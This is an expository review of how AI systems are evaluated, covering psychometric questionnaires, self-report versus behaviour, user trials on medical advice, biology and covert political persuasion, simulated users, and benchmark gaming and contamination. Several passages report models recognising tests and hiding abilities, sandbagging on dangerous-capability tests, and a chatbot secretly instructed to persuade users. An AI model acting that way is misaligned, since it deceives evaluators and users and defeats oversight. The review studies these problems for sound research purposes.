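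The same bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments, including scales and tasks about risk, that varied in their share of reverse items. The models' answers were highly consistent when nearly all the items pointed the same way, with alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, but consistency fell to about zero when half were reversed. The share of reverse items correlated with consistency at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

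Behavioural tasks had the same weakness. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B appears to prefer risk. Evaluators can fix this by switching the labels on half the problems.

The bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear. On the instruments with both kinds of items, it averaged 0.23 for ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, and 0.48 for the open ones. The average person scored 0.09. The sample of proprietary models is small and doesn't include the latest ones. Still, a published personality profile of a model deserves little trust unless the researchers balanced the items or corrected for the bias.

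### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A questionnaire with some bias could still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this on 17 models with one questionnaire each on sexism, racism and morality. They paired each questionnaire with a task that a real user might set:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and a program counted words linked to gender stereotypes.
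- For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers compared how well-off those neighbourhoods were.
- For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which moral concerns the advice favoured.

The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the items. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. On the sexism scale, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer after the reversal only 19% of the time.

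The models' scores were either weakly related to their behaviour or related in the opposite direction to the one expected. Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more of the corresponding bias in the letters and the housing advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women. The morality scores had at best weak positive correlations with the advice.

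The study included too few models to estimate any of these correlations precisely. Even the 0.47 between sexism and racism has a 95% interval from about zero to nearly 0.8. The study also used only one task for each construct, and a different task might have given a different result. It can't establish that low sexism scores go with more sexist behaviour in general, but it gives a developer no reason to use the questionnaire instead of checking the letters.

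Jung and colleagues suggest an explanation. A blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire would measure whether the model recognises an offensive opinion.

### Questionnaires made for models

Psychological tests may fail on models because they use human concepts. Jung and colleagues cite two studies of personality tests in which the factors found in models' answers did not match those found in people's. If models' answers to the items on an extraversion scale don't correlate with one another, adding them up doesn't measure extraversion.

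*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) starts from patterns in the models' own answers. In an earlier study, 50 models had answered 1,411 items from 45 human questionnaires, and one dimension accounted for up to 47% of the variation between models. This dimension had no human equivalent because it measured how far a model presents itself as having experiences at all. A closer analysis split it into two dimensions, one covering distress, loss of control and claims such as wanting power, which developers train models to deny, and the other covering warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, which training encourages.

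Plisiecki and colleagues built a 48-item questionnaire for these two dimensions. Its scales gave similar results across three differently worded versions (a correlation of 0.84) and over eight months (0.93). The team then tested 206 open-weight models, including 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training. Warmth scores rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

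Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reversed, so by Meyer and colleagues' standard a bias towards high numbers could inflate the consistency. That bias is unlikely to explain all of it, because it would push both scales in the same direction, but the two correlated at only 0.27 across versions, and post-training raised one far more than the other. The questionnaire seems to measure a stable difference between models in what their training has taught them to say about themselves.

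Models' self-reports can differ widely from their behaviour even when the instrument is made for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced human concepts with 100 items about traits on which models visibly differ, such as verbosity. Human raters and LLM judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Verbosity was the only trait on which self-report and behaviour clearly matched.

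### A controlled experiment, step by step

A correlation between two things a model does can have several explanations, and psychologists tell them apart by changing one feature at a time. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, illustrates this with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A board of experts declared his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face, because he was reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

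Kocielnik, Han and colleagues applied the same logic to self-reports in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026). They suspected that earlier studies had found weak links between self-reports and behaviour because the Big Five traits are too broad. Even in people, such traits predict specific actions poorly. So they asked 11 models about particular behaviours, such as how carefully they intended to turn over cards in a gambling game, and then had the models play it. Other tasks tested honesty about confidence, sycophancy (giving in to other people's wrong answers) and implicit bias.

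The researchers ran each model about 54 times per task with different settings and checked whether runs with stronger stated intentions or attitudes also had more of the matching behaviour. Jung and colleagues instead ranked different models against each other. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty and 0.47 for sycophancy, while the highest correlations for any Big Five trait were only 0.06 to 0.07 on the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks.

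The higher figures have two obvious explanations. The model may have a stable tendency that shapes both its answers and its actions, or the questionnaire may influence the behaviour because its text is still in the conversation when the task begins. To separate these explanations, Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a new conversation and kept the model, instructions and other settings the same. The higher figures should persist there if they come from a stable tendency and disappear if they come from the earlier text.

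| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy and mostly remained for honesty. For implicit bias it was negative in both conditions, meaning that runs with a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes showed more stereotyping.

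To find out whether the models' answers about sycophancy or their behaviour had changed, the researchers compared each across the two conditions. The self-reports were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59, but the behaviour was not, with a correlation of −0.02. Answering the questionnaire had evidently changed how the models behaved afterwards. A developer who asked about sycophancy and tested for it in the same conversation would have mistaken this effect for a successful prediction.

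The surviving correlation for honesty is better evidence of a stable tendency, but it isn't proof, because both conversations used the same instructions and settings. It also doesn't hold for models in general. Across all tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between conversations. An evaluator would have to check for the correlation in each model and for each behaviour before relying on self-reports.

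### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Control experiments can also test why a model answered correctly. In one kind of puzzle, the letters abc change to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way, which gives pqrt. A model may get this right because it understands the analogy or because it has seen many similar strings in ordinary alphabetical order. Mitchell and Martha Lewis therefore gave people and several GPT models puzzles that used a rearranged alphabet. If *t* and *w* swap places, for example, the answer becomes pqrw. People did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, but the models did much worse.

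A model that fails might understand the analogy but lose track of the order of the unfamiliar alphabet, so the experiment needs a control for this. An experimenter can ask the model which letter comes after *s* in that alphabet. If it can't answer, the puzzle hasn't tested whether it understands the analogy. The GPT models in this study are old, so its method is now more useful than its result.

A later study by Mitchell's group used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is about a simple concept, such as inside and outside. The study asked for the rule as well as the new grid. When OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, the models' rule was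 wrong or relied on something irrelevant, such as the numbers that stood for colours in the text version. At that rate, a model that solved 80% of the puzzles would have solved only 56% by the intended rule.

A stated rule is another self-report, so Mitchell's group compared the rules with the grids the models produced. The rules and grids almost always matched, even when the grid was wrong. This makes the rules more credible, although a model could still have produced the grid first and then come up with a rule to fit it.

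Accuracy can also underestimate a model's ability. When the puzzles came as pictures, the models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to draw the grid because they misjudged its size. Psychologists distinguish competence, the ability itself, from performance, what the test taker does under test conditions. For example, infants who don't search for a hidden toy may know that it still exists but be unable to plan the movements to reach it.

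### When a model recognises the test

People often behave differently in a laboratory because they know someone is watching or guess what the experiment is about. Models may also behave differently when something in a prompt resembles a test. For example, a model could hide an ability it would use elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model could change its behaviour selectively and still get a plausible overall score.

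Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the model may recognise those as well. A test can therefore give consistent results that misrepresent how the model behaves in ordinary use. Psychologists try to make the purpose of a study hard to guess, for instance by hiding the important question among others. Vasiliuk and colleagues chose the MMPI-2 partly because its statements don't reveal what they measure.

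An evaluator can also check whether a model answers differently when it recognises a test, by giving it the same request once in the usual benchmark format and once in a conversation like those real users have. If the answers differ systematically, the benchmark score is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that the score is a good guide, because the model may have treated both as tests. Records of real use largely avoid this problem, but the evaluator doesn't control what people ask or why.

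## What happens when people use the system?

Sociologists and other social scientists observe that the effects of an AI system depend on its users and the institutions around them, as well as on the model. A chatbot may correctly identify an illness from a full list of symptoms but give the wrong answer to a patient who mentions only half of them. Another patient may get the right answer and ignore it, or have no doctor to take it to. Testing the model alone can't show how often these things happen.

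### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned this observation into a plan for evaluation. They work at Google DeepMind and borrow from system safety, a school of engineering that traces accidents to the way people and components interact as well as to faulty components. Their approach has three layers, which they illustrate with misinformation:

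- **Capability:** Does the system produce false statements? Evaluators can test its outputs, its training data and its filters.
- **Human interaction:** Do people believe the false statements? This depends on who they are, what they use the system for, and whether the application labels AI-generated text.
- **Systemic impact:** What happens to public knowledge and trust in the media when many people use the system? This depends on how people share information and whether there are institutions that check facts.

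Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time, and a finding on one layer can point to a problem on another. For example, if a system works worse for some users, its benefits may be unequally distributed across society. A harm too small to detect in individual conversations may still matter when millions of people use the system.

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023, and found few that covered human interaction or systemic impact. Studies of real-world impact were still rare in Burden and colleagues' 2025 collection.

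Other researchers have since taken up the three layers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses them to discuss why the people who label AI data disagree. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, pays more attention to feedback between models, people and institutions. One of her cases is automated house valuation. If sellers set their asking prices by a model's estimates, the model changes the market it is supposed to describe.

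### What each method can show

Social scientists have several ways to study the two upper layers:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Whether the system caused a difference between groups | Whether other people, models or settings would give the same result |
| Field study | What happens in ordinary settings, often over weeks or months | Whether the system was the cause, unless chance decided who got it |
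| Interviews and observation | Why people use the system as they do, including in ways nobody planned | How common each kind of use is |
| Survey | What people believe and say they do | What they really do, or whether the system helped |
| Usage records | What people ask, and how often | What they did with the answer |

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random who gets the system. Apart from the system, the groups then differ only by chance, so a gap between their results that is larger than chance would explain is evidence that the system had an effect. A field experiment is a randomized trial run in an ordinary setting.

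Most questions need more than one method. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Assessing Large Language Models* gives the example of AI romantic companions. Psychologists would have to run trials on how these relationships affect people's state of mind, and someone would also have to analyse how customers of companies like Replika use them. Outsiders can rarely do that analysis because the conversations are private. Some people also run models on their own computers, so no company has a record.

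Systemic effects are the hardest to study. A trial that gives a system to some people and withholds it from others can't show what happens when nearly everyone has it, because both groups live in the same society and read the same news. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies.

### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants said what they would do and which conditions they had considered. Three groups each had an AI model to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could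 use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

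In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because participants left out details and partly because the models misread their messages. But more than half of the total loss between the models' knowledge and the participants' final answers occurred when a relevant condition had come up and the participant left it out of the answer. Choosing was hard because the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant.

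Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. One participant was swayed because the AI "seemed pretty confident", and another held back information to check the model's answers later. A close reading of 30 conversations can't establish how common such habits are.

The models' scores on exam questions did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

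However, the participants were not ill. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which examines how models communicate with patients, points out that simulated scenarios have lower stakes and that people may react less emotionally to them. A frightened patient might describe symptoms either more carefully or less carefully than the participants did.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some models do well on virology questions, which has raised the worry that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use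 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work out the tasks without any teaching. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success on all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models were useless. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large reduction and a large increase.

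Other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after learning that few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

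The trial's surveys illustrate why beliefs about a system are poor evidence of its effects. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Judging from the chat logs, one reason for the disappointment may be that the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, although they gave usable instructions for growing cells.

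Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because a more skilled user or a newer model might achieve more. However, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. These chatbots can be very persuasive, but people may rarely have such conversations in daily life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla therefore built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

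After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Two other groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

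| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could easily be zero.

One reason for the small effect is that the topic seldom came up. The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings.

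Rarity doesn't explain everything, though. The covert instructions raised the share of people who met the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about

0.034/0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a conversation where it came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

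The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. In a related experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect shrank from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks. But even for people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the same calculation gives 0.14, well below the 0.36 for the open conversation.

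Usage records show how often people give a chatbot such openings. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from late September 2026, before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation.

The experiment does not rule out a larger effect from a model trained to persuade, or from one that raises politics more often. Users would notice either more easily, and even with the restrained instructions they rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A very small effect could matter on the systemic layer, since a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election.

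### ImpactBench

Each of these trials took a lot of work to answer a narrow question. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and other institutions use simulated users to cover many more questions.

The evaluation uses 809 metrics based on 26 benchmarks, some of which outside experts submitted. Each metric describes a behaviour that a judge can look for in a conversation, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning (desirable) or claiming to understand the user better than other people do (undesirable). Every metric has three scenarios, each with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. This gives 4,854 conversations per model, or 48,540 for the ten models tested.

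Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judges the conversation. In one example, a learner asks the model to choose between a design course and a programming course. The learner later stresses that the enrolment deadline is close. This tests whether the model still invites the learner to consider their own interests.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for that. Scores varied much more between models for avoiding undesirable behaviour (29.8% to 68.4%) than for showing desirable behaviour (59.2% to 75.1%). The models did worst at supporting learning, where they showed the desirable behaviour 45.9% of the time and avoided the undesirable behaviour 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a student for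 ideas, but wrote the entire essay when the student pressed for it.

The researchers instructed the simulated users to try to provoke failures, so the figures are stress-test results and only weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The 53.1% therefore does not mean that AI harms nearly half of its users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also stress that they measured models' behaviour, not its effects, so the test cannot show whether that behaviour makes people more dependent or causes them to learn less. Choosing which behaviours count as good for people is also a value judgement.

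Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations. On four metrics with several reviewers each, the AI judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric. The experts considered the conversations an adequate test of the metric in 20 of 33 assessments and were unsure in ten.

The judge and the model that played the user were both among the ten models tested, and they ranked second and third for desirable behaviour. Those rankings may be accurate, but only human grades for each model could rule out a bias in favour of these two.

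### Can simulated users stand in for people?

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench tests agents with simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored about 93. The simulated customers were too polite and cooperative, gave all their details at the start, and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agent too generously. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

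More realistic simulated users can make an assistant look worse. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes an experiment in which assistants' measured performance fell substantially when researchers trained the simulated users on real conversations. In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with simulated patients. The simulated patients got better results than the real people did, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

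Simulated users can give a nearly correct average success rate while making some tasks look too hard and others too easy. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%. But the agent's success rate with people was 30.8% on the tasks that simulated users had always failed, and only 39.0% on those with a simulated success rate of 60%. Part of the first gap may be chance, because the tasks were chosen for failing in five simulated runs and some might have succeeded in a sixth. That would not explain why people did worse than simulated users on the easier tasks.

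There is also evidence in favour of simulation. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares AI interviewers in studies with simulated and with human participants. Results from the two kinds of study were strongly correlated (0.74 or higher) on 10 of 12 measures. Simulation can therefore help a developer choose between interviewers. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate scores, though, because the correlation would be perfect even if simulated participants rated every interviewer exactly one point higher than human participants did.

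Using several simulators does not solve this problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 opinion-survey questions as people from 12 countries, and found that 58% of the variation in their errors was common to all six. Much of this common error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between two countries, but the remaining errors were still large. Using human answers from seven countries to correct the estimates for the other five lowered the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.

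Simulated users are useful for finding failures before real users encounter them. They are also useful for comparing versions of a system when earlier studies have shown that the comparison holds for real users. They don't give good estimates of how often something happens in ordinary use.

### Who is in the sample?

An average across all users can also hide differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues recruited speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. The same GPT-4o agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of the vernacular. Tests with simulated users also predicted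 results less accurately for speakers of the vernacular, so a company that relied only on such tests could easily have missed the problem.

A sample that mirrors the population may include too few members of a small group to give useful results for that group. Bean and colleagues matched their participants to the UK population and collected 600 answers for each model. A minority that makes up 3% of the population would supply about 18 of these answers, so a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. To study such a group, researchers have to recruit more of its members than a proportional sample would include, as Seshadri and colleagues did.

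The other trials have narrower samples. In the biology trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, and all came from the Boston area. They may resemble bright beginners, but the trial is ultimately about people who want to cause harm, who may have more time and motivation and whom researchers can't recruit. ImpactBench uses language models to simulate teenagers. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the tested models were less likely to suggest small steps to try alone when the simulated user was a teenager than when it was an adult, but only a study with real teenagers could show whether this affects their learning.

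People's circumstances matter as well as their language. In one conversation in the UK medical trial, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. An American exam question would not have revealed this mistake.

### Are such studies too slow?

The main objection to studying how people use models is that the models are out of date before the results appear. Bean and colleagues published their trial of GPT-4o and Llama 3 in February 2026. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. Models have improved a great deal since they were tested, so neither trial's results are a good estimate of how much today's models can help a patient or a novice.

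Some studies are much faster. Velez and colleagues finished collecting data on 1 October 2026 and released their paper on 25 November, when Claude Sonnet 5, one of their two models, was still widely used. Researchers can also add new models during a trial. Participants in the biology trial got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This keeps a trial current, but its results then apply to a mixture of models.

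Findings about people may also stay true longer than findings about models. A better model will not make voters more interested in discussing elections with a chatbot, and patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms. But a better model might ask about those symptoms, and people's habits change as they gain experience. So researchers need to repeat these trials, which costs less once they have the tasks, the scoring and a way to recruit participants.

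None of this helps a developer that has to decide next week whether to release a model. The developer could first run a field experiment for a few days, releasing the model to a small, randomly chosen share of its users and comparing them with the rest. This suits problems that show up quickly, such as wrong refunds. It would miss slow effects, such as a loss of skill, and it is the wrong way to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

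## How do tests change the field that relies on them?

People and organisations change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring it, which sociologists call reactivity. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described how American law schools responded to the rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. Some schools moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, because the ranking counted only full-time students. Some hired their own graduates for short-term jobs to raise their employment figures. The rankings were also partly self-fulfilling, because a school that dropped attracted weaker applicants, which lowered its next ranking.

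The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued around the same time that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more they distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. If teachers drill pupils for an exam, Goodhart's law predicts that the results will become a worse guide to what the pupils know, and Campbell's law predicts that the pupils will also learn less of whatever the exam leaves out.

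### How a benchmark becomes a target

A successful benchmark attracts attention and money, but poor results can reduce funding. In 1987, DARPA's first speech recognition benchmark showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods. According to *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), this helped cause a long funding slump, which ended after a neural network easily won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that chief executives now tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

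Developers then direct training effort at the test. Suppose model X would get 70% of a benchmark right without any special preparation and model Y 65%, and that practice on similar questions adds ten points without making a model better at anything else:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer trains for the test | 70% | 65% |
| Both do | 80% | 75% |
| Only Y's developer does | 70% | 75% |

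Suppose model X is better than model Y. If both developers train for the test, the scores overstate both models' abilities, but X still comes first. If only Y's developer does, Y comes first, and a customer who trusts the ranking buys the weaker model. X's developer then has a reason to train for the test too, and spends time on it that could have gone into something customers need.

The pressure can also push scores down. A developer that wants to avoid regulation may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on such tests while maintaining their performance on harmless ones.

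### What happens to the scores

That experiment is one of about 100 studies reviewed in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The review covers criticisms of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. It sorts them into nine groups, including weak construct validity, commercial pressure, gaming and saturation, and concludes that benchmarks cannot be the main source of the safety assurances that policymakers want. The team found the studies by following citations from well-known critiques, so the review is a good guide to the problems benchmarks can have, but it can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

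Contamination is the most direct problem. In 2023, researchers tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems that the site had added before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier answers. Developers rarely help outsiders check for this. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 30 models, which found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine.

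A developer can search the training data for exact copies of test questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that this misses paraphrases and datasets derived from the benchmark. Information can also leak without any copying. If a developer submits many versions of a model to the same hidden test and keeps the changes that raise the score, the developer gradually fits the model to the test questions, even though nobody at the company has read them.

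Training for a type of task is harder to judge. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not consider it malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, measured how large the distortion can be. Several research teams had trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to reason better, and reported scores averaging 27 percentage points above the original's. Wang and Heckel gave the original and the retrained versions the same brief preparation for the test. Each model practised on one question with a known answer, then on the test questions, where it was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. The gap almost vanished. This preparation teaches a model very little mathematics,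 so most of the 27 points probably came from familiarity with the task. A few versions that had learned from a stronger model kept a lead.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports a similar pattern in tests of behaviour. Training older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not their results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task less like the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, and some of this broader training carried over to very different situations. A developer who looked only at the test could have counted both kinds of training as a success.

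Selective reporting raises scores without changing the model. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions, each with an independent standard error of 3 points, and publishes only the best result. On average, the published score will be about 4.6 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Companies can also choose which benchmarks to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 different benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Outsiders often can't check the results. In one study that Eriksson and colleagues reviewed, only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing their results.

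### What happens to the research

Benchmarks also influence what researchers work on. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that many research communities rely on fewer and fewer datasets, and that researchers at a few elite institutions created the dominant ones. In another study, only a small minority of 3,765 benchmarks became widely used. Some became standards because they happened to appear alongside a model that became popular. The 231 benchmarks in company announcements suggest that attention has since spread out, but that count doesn't show how often each one appears.

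A field with a few dominant tests may drop methods that do badly on them. Deep learning improves reliably with more data and computing power, so researchers who need a record score have a strong reason to choose it. Koch and Peterson, two of the critics in the review, partly blame benchmarks for the decline of other approaches, such as Bayesian networks, after about 2014. Those approaches may also have declined because they worked less well, so it is hard to know how much was lost. The preference for large models has also favoured companies, which built 11% of the biggest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

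Mathematicians have raised a similar concern about their own field. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to work well because people who proved a famous conjecture usually had to develop ideas that others could use elsewhere, and they could explain those ideas to students. A proof produced by AI may not bring either benefit.

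The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude two months later, illustrates both sides. It first appeared as 17 million lines of computer-checked code, which nobody could read from beginning to end. But many published theorems had assumed the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that assumption. A 76,000-line version followed within a week, so people can also work on understanding a new argument.

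People who see such results as real gains can add that an unsolved problem is an unusually trustworthy test, because no training data contains the answer. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, from Epoch AI, discusses a benchmark that consists entirely of unsolved research problems. This is a good reply to doubts about the models' ability, but the medallists don't have those doubts. They worry about how the race affects mathematicians, including which questions they choose and whether they still take the time to explain a result. The number of solved problems can't show whether that worry is justified.

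### Why rankings can hold when scores do not

Hardt, who works at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks but still defends them. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test data private, but AI researchers put it on the internet and competed for years for the best scores on it. According to the usual theory, this should have made the results worthless, yet the ImageNet benchmark guided real improvements in image recognition for almost a decade.

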